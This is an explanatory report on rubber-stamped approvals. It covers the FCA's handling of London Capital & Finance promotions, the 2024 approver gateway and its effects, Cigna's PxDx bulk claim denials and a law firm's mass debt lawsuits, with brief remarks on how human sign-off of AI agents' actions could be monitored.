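The FCA contacted LCF or Sentient about misleading promotions on six occasions between January 2016 and August 2017. Each time they promised corrections and the FCA closed the file. In April 2017 its staff found that the old, misleading version of the website was back. LCF blamed its technical providers and restored the corrected page. The FCA employee on the case told colleagues the incident was probably not worth mentioning in the team's weekly report.

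Gloster found that the team responsible saw its job as checking whether a promotion's wording was misleading on its face. It treated each breach as a separate problem and did not refer LCF to the FCA's supervisors or enforcement staff. So the FCA made the same kind of check as Huisamen, with less information.

In August 2017 the team warned LCF that after another breach it would want a senior person to attest that the company had adequate controls over its promotions. LCF replied on 31 August that its material "undergoes a full approval process at all times", and the FCA closed the case four days later without asking to see the paperwork. By then Huisamen had dealt with five of the 23 promotions in the table and had put only one through all three steps, a week earlier. Bonds that LCF launched after this exchange raised more than £110 million.

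Outsiders had been more suspicious. One member of the public called the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 to raise detailed concerns. In the first call, the person said LCF might be a pyramid scheme, but the call centre passed on only the questions about LCF's permissions and its approver. Some call handlers reassured callers that the bonds were reputable because LCF was an authorised firm. An anonymous letter in January 2017 alleged that LCF was lending investors' money to companies controlled by its "main players".

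The FCA told Gloster that it had limited resources and had to set priorities. She accepted this in general, but not as an excuse in LCF's case, because the warnings were so many and so specific. Investors couldn't make up for the regulator's inaction because they didn't know about the earlier breaches. New City Agenda's *London Capital & Finance* criticises the FCA for keeping all six interventions confidential even though it had the power to publish details of misleading promotions. The FCA finally made LCF withdraw its promotions in December 2018, after a member of its intelligence team came across LCF's name in a report about another firm.

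### Signs of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is easier to see in an approver's files than in a single signature. At LCF, the clearest sign was missing evidence. An inspector could have picked one claim, such as the three-year review of borrowers, and asked for the supporting accounts. For most of the borrowers, no such accounts existed or could have existed.

Some promotions went out even though their sign-off forms were missing. On 5 June 2018 Huisamen signed five forms for four promotions, two of which were full information memoranda. The forms followed a template that he had written for another firm and had not adapted to LCF's business, and the same assurances appeared in one promotion after another. The FCA describes no promotion that he refused, even after he had put his doubts in writing. Faults that he had promised to correct kept recurring, which suggests that nobody was comparing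 new material with the FCA's earlier letters.

None of these signs is proof. A careful approver may refuse very little because clients fix their drafts first, and similar products produce similar forms. Approvers who know that a regulator counts refusals can refuse a few harmless items for show. Missing evidence is harder to explain away, but someone at the regulator has to read the files to check for it.

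Software that sends an AI agent's proposed actions to an approver could record how long each decision took, which documents the approver opened and how often they refused. A regulator could then easily compare hundreds of approvers. At LCF, such records would probably have revealed the rushed approvals and unopened loan files. They would not have included Huisamen's conflicts register or his compliance reports, which are the best evidence that he knew what was wrong when he signed.

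## The 2024 gateway for approvers and what it changed

Since 7 February 2024, a licensed firm has needed a specific permission from the FCA to approve another company's financial promotions. The FCA calls the application process the gateway. It has given the FCA a list of approvers and a way to limit each one to products it understands. It is much harder to tell whether investors lose less money as a result, because the FCA had few figures on bad approvals before the reform and several other rules changed around the same time.

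### The Treasury's diagnosis

The Treasury first consulted on a gateway in July 2020, eighteen months after LCF collapsed. The Treasury's response, *Regulatory Framework for Approval of Financial Promotions* (2021), describes three weaknesses that the failed minibonds had already exposed: approvers without relevant expertise, approvers who took issuers' claims on trust, and the FCA's lack of an up-to-date list of approvers.

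An application process can screen out firms that lack expertise, and it also produces a list of approvers. It does less about approvers who understand a product but don't check it, or who find problems and approve it anyway. Equity for Growth, for example, knew about the commissions that its brochures left out. The Treasury expected closer supervision to make approvers more careful, but that depends on what the FCA does after granting permission.

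The Treasury considered making approval a regulated activity, like giving investment advice. It chose a lighter option, a general ban on approving other companies' promotions that the FCA could lift for individual firms. It mainly wanted to treat approving another company's advert the same way as a licensed firm advertising its own products, which isn't a regulated activity. This choice later mattered to investors because the ombudsman service generally handles complaints only about regulated activities.

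Most of the 26 respondents supported a gateway. Some critics feared that too many approvers would stop approving adverts, which would raise prices and might leave newer industries with nobody, or only a competitor, to approve theirs. Others thought a gateway would achieve little if the FCA supervised licensed firms badly, and pointed out that it wouldn't cover those firms' own promotions.

### The permission and its exemptions

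Section 20 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 put the ban into law by adding section 55NA to the 2000 Act. The FCA can refuse permission if refusal would advance its objectives, which include protecting consumers. It can also grant a narrower permission than the firm asked for, and can narrow or cancel it later. One ground for cancellation is that the firm has neither given nor refused an approval for at least 12 months, so a firm that refused every request wouldn't lose its permission for lack of use.

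The FCA grants permission by type of product. A firm might be able to approve adverts for crowdfunded shares but not for crypto. The Treasury decided against making the FCA consider each promotion, which would have made the regulator the approver. The FCA has warned firms not to assume they can competently approve promotions for every investment of a type just because their permission covers that type.

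Unlicensed companies have good reason to check on the FCA's public register that their approver has the right permission. The Treasury explained that a company commits a crime if it publishes a promotion that its approver had no power to approve, and that its contracts with the resulting customers may be unenforceable.

The FCA's *Approving financial promotions* lists three exemptions. A firm can approve promotions without the permission if they are for companies in its own group, for its appointed representatives' regulated work, or for its own products when an unlicensed company will publish the promotion. Licensed firms can still publish their own promotions without an approver.

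The gateway would have applied to LCF only until June 2016, while it relied on Sentient. After that, LCF had its own licence and could have carried on as it did. Other rules would probably stop it today. A permanent FCA ban on the mass marketing of speculative minibonds to ordinary investors has applied since January 2021, and the FCA's newer competence rules cover both a firm's own promotions and those it approves for others.

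The Treasury exempted appointed representatives because the licensed firm behind them must already have the expertise to oversee their work. The Equity for Growth case gives reason to doubt that this requirement is enough, since two of the firm's representatives used its misleading brochures to sell minibonds. But the exemption covers only promotions that the representative itself prepared, so an approver would still need permission for a brochure written by the issuer.

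### What approvers must check

The FCA introduced the main new duties of approvers in December 2022 and February 2023, slightly before the gateway, as part of a wider tightening of its rules on high-risk investments. These duties are now in *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions*.

The people responsible for an approval must be competent in the type of investment, and a firm without such people must decline to give the approval. The approvers don't need to know the business that the investment will fund. For example, somebody approving an advert for unlisted shares in a mining company must understand unlisted shares but needn't understand mining. However, the FCA's guidance also expects an approver to judge whether the business is commercially viable and could deliver the advertised return. An approver who knows nothing about mining will need help with that,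 and the guidance allows some reliance on independent advisers.

One respondent to the FCA's consultation argued that approvers should not have to assess viability, because investors would then take approval as an endorsement of the product. The FCA replied in its September 2023 policy statement that approval is not a recommendation to buy. An approver only has to establish that the claims in the advert are attainable. But a claimed return of 12% a year is attainable only if the business can earn enough to pay it, so the approver ends up assessing much of what an investor would want to know.

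The guidance suggests checks such as looking into the directors' backgrounds, reading the accounts and business plan, and finding out whether fees or commissions threaten the advertised return. If the advert mentions a tax benefit, the approver should consider whether the product qualifies for it. These checks would have exposed the 25.5% deduction and the false ISA status at LCF if someone had read the documents instead of asking the managers.

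Approvers must also monitor a promotion for as long as it runs, even if they lose their permission. The FCA expects them to check whether the issuer is spending the money as it said it would, which might have alerted Independent Portfolio Managers to what CBD Energy was doing. Software can do some of this monitoring. The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) praises an approver whose software detects changes to clients' websites. Such a tool would probably have spotted the return of LCF's old website in 2017.

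Every quarter, the approver must obtain a written statement from the company that there has been no material change. This is a weak check because the company is vouching for its own conduct, and the FCA tells approvers not to rely on it alone. It still has some value, because an approver that gets no reply must consider withdrawing its approval, and a false statement is useful evidence later. The first statement is due no less than three months after approval, so a ten-week campaign may never need one.

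The rule on conflicts of interest requires approvers to take "all appropriate steps to identify and to prevent or manage" them. It doesn't forbid an approver from acting as trustee or director, or from earning commission on the same bonds. A firm with the same mix of roles as Equity for Growth could still argue that it was managing the conflict.

Promotions that ordinary investors are likely to see must give the approver's name and the date of approval. On a small online advert, the approver's registration number and a link are enough. Investors can then look up the firm. The name may also make a risky investment look safer, particularly to people who don't know how little an approval guarantees.

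For products under the mass-marketing ban, the approver must assess the investor as well as check the advert. Before an unlicensed company can send the promotion to a wealthy investor or one who has self-certified as sophisticated, the approver must make a preliminary assessment of whether the product suits that person, considering their finances, aims and experience of similar investments. This takes far more work than approving one text for everybody, but the approver can catch a mismatch between product and investor that rewording the advert wouldn't fix.

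The same chapter of rules forbids firms from approving a promotion that someone will make in a personal visit, a telephone conversation or any "other interactive dialogue". An approver can check the text of a brochure before it goes out, but can't check in advance what someone will say in a conversation. Anyone who approves an AI agent's work in advance will face the same difficulty if the agent chooses its words or actions in response to other people.

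### No limit on the number of approvals

The FCA sets no numerical limit on how many promotions a firm may approve. Applicants must show that they have enough resources for the number they expect to approve. They must also state their fees, the revenue they expect from approvals and what share of their income that would be. Firms already approving promotions also had to submit a spreadsheet of their approvals from the previous 12 months.

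The FCA could probably limit how many approvals an individual firm gives, because section 55NA lets it attach whatever terms it considers appropriate, but it doesn't seem to have published an example of such a limit. Without one, the number on the firm's application is only a forecast. A firm could predict 50 approvals a year and give 500 with the same staff without breaking any rule on volume, although it might well break the rules on competence and checking. The FCA would learn the number from the firm's half-yearly report, which might arrive more than seven months after the increase began.

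The number of approvals a firm reports is also a poor measure of how much material it checked. Under the FCA's *SUP 16.31 Financial promotion approval reporting*, a web page, an email and a banner that carry the same message about the same product count as one approval. This prevents double counting, but a firm that reports 20 approvals may have checked 20 items or several hundred.

Applicants must describe the experience of the people who will do the approving, but don't have to tell the FCA when other employees replace them. The FCA relies on the firm to hire competent replacements, or to stop approving the products concerned and report the loss of expertise. In a very small firm, the permission could depend entirely on one person's expertise.

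### The argument over notifying the FCA

In December 2022 the FCA proposed that approvers notify it of every approval within a week, so that it could examine adverts while they were running. Of the 23 respondents on this point, 43% disagreed and 39% agreed. Most of those who disagreed came from crowdfunding and "buy now, pay later", a form of credit that lets shoppers delay or spread their payments. They said the burden would be out of proportion to the risk.

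One firm said it approved about 60 promotional items a week, or roughly 3,100 a year. The FCA had assumed that each approver would submit between 10 and 100 notifications a year, and that each notification would take a compliance officer an hour, costing about £48 to £53. On that basis, 60 a week would take one and a half full-time staff and cost at least £148,000 a year, though the figure would fall if many of the items belonged to the same campaigns.

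Five respondents doubted that the FCA could read the notifications as fast as they arrived, which was reasonable after its failure to connect its own warnings to LCF. But even an unread notification can be useful. If a member of the public called about a suspicious advert, the FCA could immediately find the advert, its approver and everything else that approver had passed for the same company.

The FCA conceded most of this in 2023. Approvers now have to notify it of an approval only for crypto and for products under the mass-marketing ban, such as speculative minibonds. The FCA said it would have reviewed these promotions first. The notification must include the promotion, the issuer's company number and, where relevant, the highest return advertised to ordinary investors. For any product, approvers must also report within seven days if they withdraw or amend an approval because the promotion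 could harm consumers or because they doubt the client's integrity. The FCA can ask for more notifications from a firm it is concerned about.

A refusal doesn't trigger the same duty, but a firm that turns down a promotion because the product may not be legitimate should consider whether the FCA would reasonably expect to be told. The half-yearly reports don't include the number of refusals. An issuer can still take a rejected brochure to another approver, although there are fewer firms to try and the FCA is somewhat more likely to find out.

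Approvers must report every six months, even if they have approved nothing. They report the number of approvals by product type, the complaints received, and their revenue from approvals, from regulated business and overall. The revenue figures should help the FCA spot firms that depend on approval fees, but they don't show dependence on a single client. Approval revenue also excludes fees for related work. At Equity for Growth, approval fees were only 22% of what the firm earned from the four issuers.

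The early reports had gaps. The FCA reminded several approvers to ask their clients about complaints, since an unhappy investor is more likely to complain to the company that took the money than to its approver. Some approvers include approvals in a larger service with no separate fee, and the FCA told them to assign part of their revenue to approvals. The FCA doesn't seem to have published totals from the reports.

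### Whether investors can complain about an approver

Investors still have no general right to take an approver to the ombudsman service. The FCA decided against one in 2023 because it thought the right would add little protection, might give investors unrealistic hopes of redress, and could make it harder to keep a viable market of approvers. The last reason has some merit, since a firm that charges £2,500 to approve a brochure might reasonably refuse the work if it could face millions of pounds of claims.

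About 90% of the 19 respondents to this question agreed with the FCA, but most respondents to the consultation represented firms, which would have faced the complaints. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, strongly disagreed. It argued that people with a valid complaint should be able to use the ombudsman when a licensed firm is responsible for some or all of their losses.

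The panel has the better argument on principle, because investors never choose the approver and have no contract with it. The FCA was right that many investors would win an award and collect nothing, as happened with Independent Portfolio Managers, but that is a reason to make approvers hold insurance or capital. The application forms include no approver questions about either.

In place of a right to complain, the FCA offered to consider using its own powers to obtain redress if an approval had caused significant harm. Investors therefore depend on the FCA's priorities, and its handling of Independent Portfolio Managers and Equity for Growth is not encouraging.

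The ombudsman can still consider an approval that was ancillary to a regulated activity, as in Miss C's case. Investors therefore have a better chance of redress from a firm that took on extra roles, with the conflicts of interest they bring, than from one that stayed independent. This gives an approver that wants to avoid complaints a reason to stay out of those roles, which is good for its independence but doesn't help anyone it misleads.

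The compensation scheme doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't cover losses caused purely by an unlicensed issuer's failure. RPC's *Money Covered* (2026) reports that the Treasury proposed in February 2026 to bring appointed representatives within the ombudsman's scope. For approvers, the FCA said in 2023 that it would reconsider the position as part of a wider review of the gateway.

### Who got through

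The FCA said it would judge the gateway by applications and their outcomes, its supervisory interventions and enforcement action over approvals, and data from approvers, such as complaints. Only the application figures are reasonably complete.

Firms that applied between 6 November 2023 and 6 February 2024 could continue approving promotions until the FCA decided their applications. In reply to a freedom of information request in autumn 2025, the FCA said it had approved 75 of the 107 firms that applied in that window and rejected one. Thirty had withdrawn their applications, and one was still under assessment. Another 27 firms had applied since the window closed, and 17 of them had received permission. The FCA had not cancelled any permissions.

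The regulator had expected between 47 and 100 applicants, and in 2022 it knew of only 39 active approvers. The figures don't show whether it had been unaware of more than half the market or whether many firms applied as a precaution. If it had been unaware, that would have been hard to discover without a gateway.

The single rejection among 107 applications may understate how strict the process was, because the withdrawals probably include some firms that expected to fail. The FCA can publish its refusals, so these firms had a good reason to withdraw first. Others may have decided that the business wasn't worth the trouble. Of the 106 applications with an outcome, 29% didn't lead to permission, so the process was more than a formality. It would help to know how many successful applicants received a narrower permission than they had asked for, because limiting firms to their areas of expertise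 was one of the Treasury's main aims.

The predicted shortage of approvers has not appeared in the totals. The two groups together add up to 92 successful applicants, more than twice the number of approvers the FCA knew about in 2022. Some industries may still have few approvers, and the application figures don't cover prices.

### How approvers have behaved since

The best public evidence on the quality of approvals is the FCA's review of ten approvers, published on 27 May 2026 (Slaughter and May, *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin*, 2026). The firms approved promotions for buy now, pay later, crowdfunding and corporate finance businesses. The FCA found that the strongest firms made sure every promotion was accurate and reached the right audience (*Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*). Some others approved adverts with unsubstantiated claims,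 or let ordinary investors see material meant for professionals. In some cases firms used a third party's templates instead of doing proper checks, much as Huisamen had reused his own.

One firm had to carry out a remediation exercise, and some websites are now closed to ordinary customers. The FCA didn't publish the number of firms with failings or the number of promotions it sampled, so the review gives no failure rate. It is also unclear whether the ten firms were typical. The review does show that some firms continued to approve adverts without adequate checks under the new system. Crowdfunding and buy-now-pay-later, two of the three industries in the review, had supplied most of the opposition to universal notification. The FCA now receives routine notifications for few of their promotions.

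Crypto is a harder test because the approver is often the only UK-licensed firm involved. Since October 2023, adverts for most cryptoassets have counted as financial promotions. A crypto business registered with the FCA under the money-laundering rules can publish its own adverts but can't approve anyone else's. According to the FCA's *Cryptoasset firms*, businesses with neither a licence nor a registration, including those overseas, can advertise to UK customers through an approver.

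The FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* lists approvers for crypto firms among the sources of that quarter's most common breaches. They may have been worse than other approvers, or the FCA may have found their mistakes more easily because it receives a copy of every crypto promotion they approve. The FCA also challenged an approver about a client that the FCA believed was already advertising illegally. The approver then began requiring prospective clients to block UK visitors from their websites, apps and social media pages before it would take them on.

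A&O Shearman's *UK FCA webpage on the use of s.21 approvers by cryptoasset firms* (2026) explains that many crypto firms may need approvers less after 25 October 2027, when a new licensing regime for crypto begins. The lawyers Davis and Lakeman describe the FCA's first court action under the crypto promotion rules, which it brought in February 2026 against an offshore platform rather than an approver.

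The FCA doesn't appear to have announced any enforcement action over an approval given since the gateway took effect. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, because such cases take years and the FCA opened only 18 enforcement investigations into firms in 2024, down from 61 in 2022.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The FCA's most prominent figure on promotions is the number that licensed firms amended or withdrew after the regulator intervened. This was 573 in 2021, 8,582 in 2022, 10,008 in 2023 and 19,766 in 2024. The total almost doubled in the gateway's first year, but attributing the increase to the gateway would be a mistake.

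The total covers both promotions that licensed firms issued for themselves and those they approved for others, and the FCA doesn't separate the two. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers, accounted for 46% of the 2024 total. FIN.'s *FCA 2024 fin proms data shows increased action against misleading adverts* reports that one firm withdrew 6,792 promotions in a single quarter, many of them old ones removed as a precaution. Without that firm, the increase from 2023 would have been about 30%.

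The number also depends on how closely the FCA monitors adverts. It grew fifteenfold between 2021 and 2022, before the gateway existed, and adverts are unlikely to have become fifteen times worse in a year. The FCA's measures of supervision and enforcement have the same problem, because more interventions could mean that approvers are doing worse or that the FCA is catching more of their failures.

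Even a reliably measured fall in investors' losses could have several causes besides the gateway. The minibond marketing ban removed much of the most dangerous business three years before the gateway, and the new rules for approvers took effect a year before it. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, followed in July 2023, and the crypto rules in October. Meanwhile, Google and Meta began to accept financial adverts only if a licensed firm had made or approved them, which probably sent some companies to approvers for the first time.

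Some companies may also have turned to the exemptions for wealthy and sophisticated investors, as the FCA had foreseen, and others may have become appointed representatives of a licensed firm. Approvals under an exemption from the gateway don't appear in the half-yearly reports, so the reported market could shrink and appear to improve while the same investments still reached the public another way.

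The FCA couldn't quantify the benefits of the new reporting rules, but it estimated that they would cost between £0.45 million and £4.68 million over ten years. The rules would pay for themselves if, over that decade, they prevented losses equal to a third of the bond sales made through Equity for Growth's misleading brochures. This leaves out the £5,000 application fee and the cost of more careful checks, but the reform seems worth its cost even if it prevents only an occasional disaster.

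The FCA promised to review the new system within 24 months of its start, by February 2026. It doesn't appear to have published that review, and its study of ten approvers in May examined their conduct, not the design of the gateway. The FCA could run a better test with records it already has. Existing approvers listed a year of past approvals when they applied, so FCA staff could grade a random sample from those lists and another from the same firms' recent approvals against the same rules. The comparison would miss firms that never applied and couldn't separate the gateway's effect from the Consumer Duty's, but it would measure whether the adverts had become more honest.

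## Doctors and lawyers who sign machine-prepared decisions in bulk

The UK approvers whose figures the FCA had seen passed an average of three or four adverts a week. When software prepares the decisions, one professional can sign thousands in a day. Professionals signed in bulk at the US health insurer Cigna, whose doctors rejected claims in batches that a computer had selected, and at a Georgia law firm, whose lawyers sued people for debt using papers that software and support staff had prepared. In both cases a professional signed the decision, and the public was entitled to think that a professional had also made it.

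### How PxDx worked

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Cigna employs doctors called medical directors to do this. Traditionally, a nurse screened each claim before the medical director saw it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated Cigna in 2023. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that a single refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to refuse it.

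Cigna adopted a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to make refusing claims cheaper. It drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compared the codes on a claim with the list. Cigna could pay automatically if they matched. Otherwise, the software sent the claim to a medical director, who could refuse a whole batch with one electronic signature. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening any patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

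In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. If a full review cost a few hundred dollars, adding the test would save money only if the doctors did much less than a full review. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

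Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed nearly 80 doctors working on them full-time for those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 of the claims, and two others refused more than 80,000 and 63,000. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their cases.

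Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was among the patients Cigna refused. A $350 blood test confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor had suspected, but Cigna decided the test was unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. His case doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong, and so few patients appealed that Cigna itself would have had trouble finding out.

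### Cigna's defence and the court case

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine care and doesn't deny anyone treatment, because the review happens after treatment. *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), written by lawyers for Cigna and for the patients suing it, sets out both sides' arguments. In it, Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Cigna also says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but gives no figure of its own.

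Cigna's better argument is that medical judgement belongs in setting the policy. If its experts have already decided from good evidence that a test is pointless for a certain diagnosis, applying that policy to one more claim takes little judgement, and a doctor who opened every file might rarely change the result. But a pair of codes leaves out most of what is particular to a patient, so a doctor who looks only at the codes can't notice when the policy doesn't fit. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they saw lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

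Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Their plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd refused to accept that an algorithm could make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

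Drozd was ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so he made no finding about how the doctors worked. He also removed three plaintiffs after a Cigna medical officer swore that their insurance claims had not gone through PxDx.

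The case is still far from trial, which the court had earlier set for 30 November 2027. In August 2026, lawyers for the two sides asked the court for slightly later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). Under their timetable, the patients would ask to represent a wider class on 29 October 2026, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the first lawsuit, neither case appears to have produced a ruling on whether Cigna's doctors did enough.

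### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Health insurers in California denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025). State law already required a licensed doctor or another competent clinician to make any denial on medical grounds. SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, specifies what the clinician has to do.

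Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons of medical necessity. A clinician competent in the specific medical issues must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their clinical history. A doctor who sees only two codes can't weigh these things. The law also covers claims submitted after treatment, as PxDx claims were.

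When a health plan refuses a request, California law also requires it to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This could slow bulk signing, because a medical director who refuses 60,000 claims in a month would get 600 calls if treating doctors phoned about only 1% of them. The state regulator can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

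But the law sets no minimum time for a health plan's review and no limit on how many refusals one clinician may sign. It sets only maximum times. A plan must decide an ordinary request made before treatment within five working days, and an urgent one within 72 hours. A plan could have software summarise each patient's history and give its doctors 20 seconds to read the summary. A court would then have to decide whether the doctor had really considered the history.

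The law lets health plan staff without a clinical licence give approvals, but it is stricter about refusals. This makes sense because the main danger for the patient is a wrong refusal. A sign-off rule for AI agents could similarly let an insurer's agent pay a claim by itself but not reject one.

Other states have followed. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone can't refuse a claim on medical grounds. Banning AI from acting alone would change little at an insurer like Cigna, where a doctor already signed every PxDx refusal. The law would also have to define the doctor's role, as California's does.

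### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR on 1 January 2026. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in advance, which is called prior authorisation. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because the selected treatments account for a small share of spending and relatively few patients use them.

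When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the pilot in 2025, it promised that licensed clinicians would make any final decision to refuse a request. It doesn't appear to have set a minimum time for each decision or a limit on how many a clinician can make.

The companies earn a percentage of the savings that their reviews produce. DLA Piper (2026) explains that CMS doesn't expect this to encourage refusals, because it will monitor them and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot. This safeguard is weak unless the monitoring is very good. WISeR companies have a financial reason to sign refusals that can do harm, just as the UK approvers had a financial reason to sign off misleading adverts.

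Most of the early evidence is about delay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained internal records from the first few months and reports that the companies often missed the 72-hour target for replies and left one request unanswered for 83 days. In Washington State, the University of Washington's medical system told Sen. Cantwell's office in April that approvals were taking 15 to 20 days. Before the pilot, urgent requests had taken one day and standard requests three. These figures come from critics of the pilot and hospitals affected by it, but they are specific. They don't establish whether the delays came from a shortage of clinicians or from the technical failures that EFF also found.

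There is much less evidence on whether the refusals are right. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that the signatories asked for refusal rates, the results of appeals and the findings of the first audit. They pointed to Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, where a 2018 government report found that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. Patients probably appeal their strongest cases, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all refusals were wrong, but the rate is high enough to give a regulator reason to check the rest. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that WISeR faces possible repeal.

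### One lawyer and 138,000 lawsuits

Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, collected credit-card debts for banks and for companies that buy unpaid debts. It filed more than 350,000 debt lawsuits in the state between 2009 and 2013, with 8 to 16 lawyers at any one time and hundreds of other staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued the firm and its three main partners in July 2014.

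According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), support staff decided whom to sue, calculated the debt and drafted the papers. They and an automated system checked whether the debtor had gone bankrupt and whether the debt was too old to enforce. The lawyers then checked the papers for spelling and grammar. The firm expected them to spend no more than a minute on each suit.

The CFPB alleged that one lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in 2009 and 2010, or 85% of the firm's total for those years. It later gave the figure as "over 130,000". A lawyer working 2,000 hours a year would have had about 104 seconds for each of the 138,000 suits, with no time left for meetings, email or court. Spending one minute on each would have taken 2,300 hours.

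Most of the people sued either lost automatically because they didn't appear in court or agreed to settle. When people did respond, the firm's lawyers routinely dropped the case. They dropped more than 40,000 cases after serving the papers, and people with their own lawyer were almost four times more likely to have their case dropped. The CFPB believed the firm often had no evidence for its claims. Errors in such a system can easily stay hidden because people who struggle to defend themselves are less likely to expose them.

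The firm could have afforded a better check. In 2013 it filed about 60,000 suits, and reviewing each for five minutes would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of two and a half full-time lawyers. Five minutes per decision would have been a serious expense for Cigna, which had far more decisions to make and much less money at stake in each.

### The "meaningful involvement" test

US law forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a letter or lawsuit comes from a lawyer. Courts have extended this to documents that a lawyer did sign, if no lawyer was meaningfully involved in preparing them. The statute doesn't mention meaningful involvement, as the law firm Severson & Werson points out. A person who receives a lawyer's letter may assume that a lawyer has looked at the debt and thinks it is owed, so a signature without that judgement can be deceptive even if the debt is real.

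The Hanna firm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that regulating lawyers is the states' responsibility and that the CFPB was making it harder for creditors to use the courts. In *CFPB v. Hanna* (2015), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected both arguments. She noted that the Supreme Court had applied the debt-collection law to lawyers' court work since 1995, and that Congress had given the CFPB limited authority over lawyers. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the CFPB's allegations were true.

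The CFPB lost its next major case on the same theory. Between July 2011 and October 2017, the Ohio law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis sent 4.2 million letters demanding payment. The letters carried the firm's name and the words "Attorneys at Law", but no lawyer reviewed each debtor's account or formed a view on whether the debt was valid before the firm sent them.

But the lawyers had done a lot of work beforehand. They vetted the creditors, sampled account documents and obtained guarantees that the debts were valid. They wrote the letter templates and set the criteria that software used to remove people who shouldn't receive a letter. They also trained and audited the staff. Judge Donald Nugent decided that this was meaningful involvement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018). He found "no specific test" for it and said that courts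 had to consider all the circumstances. The ruling doesn't settle whether a proper review takes 30 seconds, five minutes or two hours, a question raised earlier in insideARM (2018), a trade publication for debt collectors.

The CFPB's evidence was also weak. Its expert surveyed 634 people, and 40% of those who read the Weltman letter thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those who read a version with "collection services" in place of "attorneys at law". Nugent did not find the expert credible, and the CFPB offered no proof that the letters had made anybody pay a debt they would otherwise have questioned. Its case was further weakened because Richard Cordray, who ran the CFPB when it sued, had approved very similar letters from the same firm when he was Ohio's attorney general.

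The Weltman ruling doesn't mean that a court would have accepted what the CFPB alleged about Hanna, because a lawsuit, unlike a demand letter, can lead to a judgment against someone who never replies. Weltman did require a lawyer to review the account before it sued anyone, so the firm was using something close to sign-off within limits for the letters and per-action sign-off for the lawsuits. That division is sensible because spending five minutes on each of the 4.2 million letters would have occupied about 28 full-time lawyers for the whole period, and the debtor could still dispute the debt before anything irreversible happened.

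### What approvals per hour can prove

In the Hanna case, dividing the hours available by the number of signatures gives the longest average time the signer could have spent on each one. To calculate this, nobody has to open a file or prove what the signer was thinking.

It also avoids part of the dispute over PxDx. Cigna denies that its doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, but the doctor with 121,000 refusals in two months had about 320 working hours, or less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else. If the number of refusals is right, she couldn't have read each patient's history, whatever the true average was.

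A high rate of sign-offs doesn't always mean rubber-stamping, because the law may not require a separate judgement each time. Weltman's lawyers spent no time on most letters and still won. A regulator must therefore first decide whether the law requires sign-off on each action or allows sign-off within limits. If it allows limits, the regulator should ask how carefully the professional set and tested them, and the number of actions per hour is of little use.

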